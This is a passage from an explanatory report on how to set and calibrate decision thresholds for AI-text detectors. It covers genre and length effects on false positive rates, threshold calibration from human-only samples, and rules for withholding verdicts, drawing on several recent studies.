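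The gain from separate thresholds averaged about 18 points over the 15 detectors, but a real user would gain less because Su and colleagues chose the thresholds on the test texts. Part of the gain may also have nothing to do with detection, because if AI texts outnumber human ones in a domain, a low threshold raises accuracy by labelling nearly everything "AI". Even detectors that scored below 60% with one threshold reached 78% or more with separate ones, which suggests that this happened.

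Length is easier to handle than genre because software can measure it exactly. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, worked out how a fixed threshold should behave as texts get shorter. Many untrained detectors average a measurement over a text's tokens, and an average over few tokens is noisier. If human texts have the same average score at every length, a threshold set at length *n*₀ should flag this share of human texts at length *n*:

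false positive rate = 1 − Φ(*z* × √(*n*/*n*₀))

Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve below *z*, and *z* is 1.645 when the threshold flags 5% of human texts at the original length. A threshold set on texts of 200 tokens should then flag 36% of human texts of 10 tokens. The measured rate was 29% for Binoculars. It was 1% for a detector that uses only GPT-2's average log-probability, because GPT-2 predicts human text less well when there is little context. The GPT-2 detector's threshold is therefore too strict for short texts, and it misses AI text it could have caught.

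Janga and Zhan then set a threshold for each length with a method that needs only human texts. Suppose a school has 99 human texts of a given length. It flags a new text only if at most four of them score at least as high. If the new text is also human and comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the chance of a false positive is 5%. Across 300 random splits of the data, the false positive rate averaged 5.0% for every detector at every length.

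That average hides two weaknesses. A threshold set with 100 human texts could have an actual false positive rate anywhere from about 2% to 10%. With 1,500 texts, the range narrowed to about 4% to 6%. Setting thresholds by length also didn't correct for differences between genres. At 50 tokens, the log-probability detector flagged 13.2% of human Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of human news passages. Covering five genres and six lengths would take 30 thresholds, and at 500 human texts per threshold, a user would have to collect 15,000 texts.

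*Group-Adaptive Threshold Optimization for Robust AI-Generated Text Detection* (Jung, Fuertes Panizo and colleagues, 2025) also proposes thresholds that differ between groups of texts. Any such method can reduce detection in the groups that get stricter thresholds. In the Kazakh study, *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, thresholds fitted to 50-word texts cut false positives at that length to 1.5%, and the detector still caught 79% of the AI excerpts. But in a version of the detector also trained on shorter texts, applying such thresholds to every text lowered detection of one Kazakh language model's outputs from 69% to 61%, because they were naturally short.

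When a detector's scores for human and AI text are far apart, its best threshold can vary between conditions with little effect on its errors. In Jabarian and Imas's test, Pangram's best thresholds ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1.000 for novels, but with a single threshold of 0.5 it flagged none of the 1,992 human texts and missed under 3% of AI texts from each model. The exact threshold made little difference because most of its scores were very close to 0 or 1.

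### Declining to judge

A detector can also return no verdict where it is weak. If A returns none for genre 5, it makes 6.4 errors per 100 texts, and someone has to read the 20 texts in that genre. This is better than using A everywhere if reading a text is less than 28% as bad as an error, because A's error rate in that genre is 28%. It is better than using B everywhere if reading a text is less than 38% as bad as an error.

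A user who also has B can do better by using A for genres 1 to 4 and B for genre 5. This gives an average error of 10%, lower than either detector alone, and leaves no texts for the user to read. Both plans depend on recognising the genre, and the second also needs a detector that works on genre 5. At CLIN33, Elsevier's team had no detector that worked on poems.

Janga and Zhan tested a rule for withholding verdicts based on text length. They estimated the share of AI texts each detector caught at each length, and withheld all verdicts at that length if even an optimistic estimate fell below a chosen minimum. The rule doesn't depend on a text's score, so it doesn't change the false positive rate of the remaining verdicts.

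When the rule required a detector to catch at least 80% of AI texts, it allowed no verdicts from any of the three detectors at any of the six lengths up to 200 tokens. When the minimum was 50%, it allowed verdicts only from Binoculars at 200 tokens, where Binoculars caught 59% of AI texts. By their formula, the log-probability detector would need about 1,100 tokens to catch 80%. The result reflects weak detectors as much as short texts, since Pangram did well on most passages under 50 words in Jabarian and Imas's test.

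Refusals can also make a detector look better than it is, because its score then covers only the texts it accepted. OriginalityAI returned an error for some of the passages under 50 words, so Jabarian and Imas left it out of that comparison. And if a website publishes every text its detector declines to judge, someone can get AI reviews published just by keeping them short.
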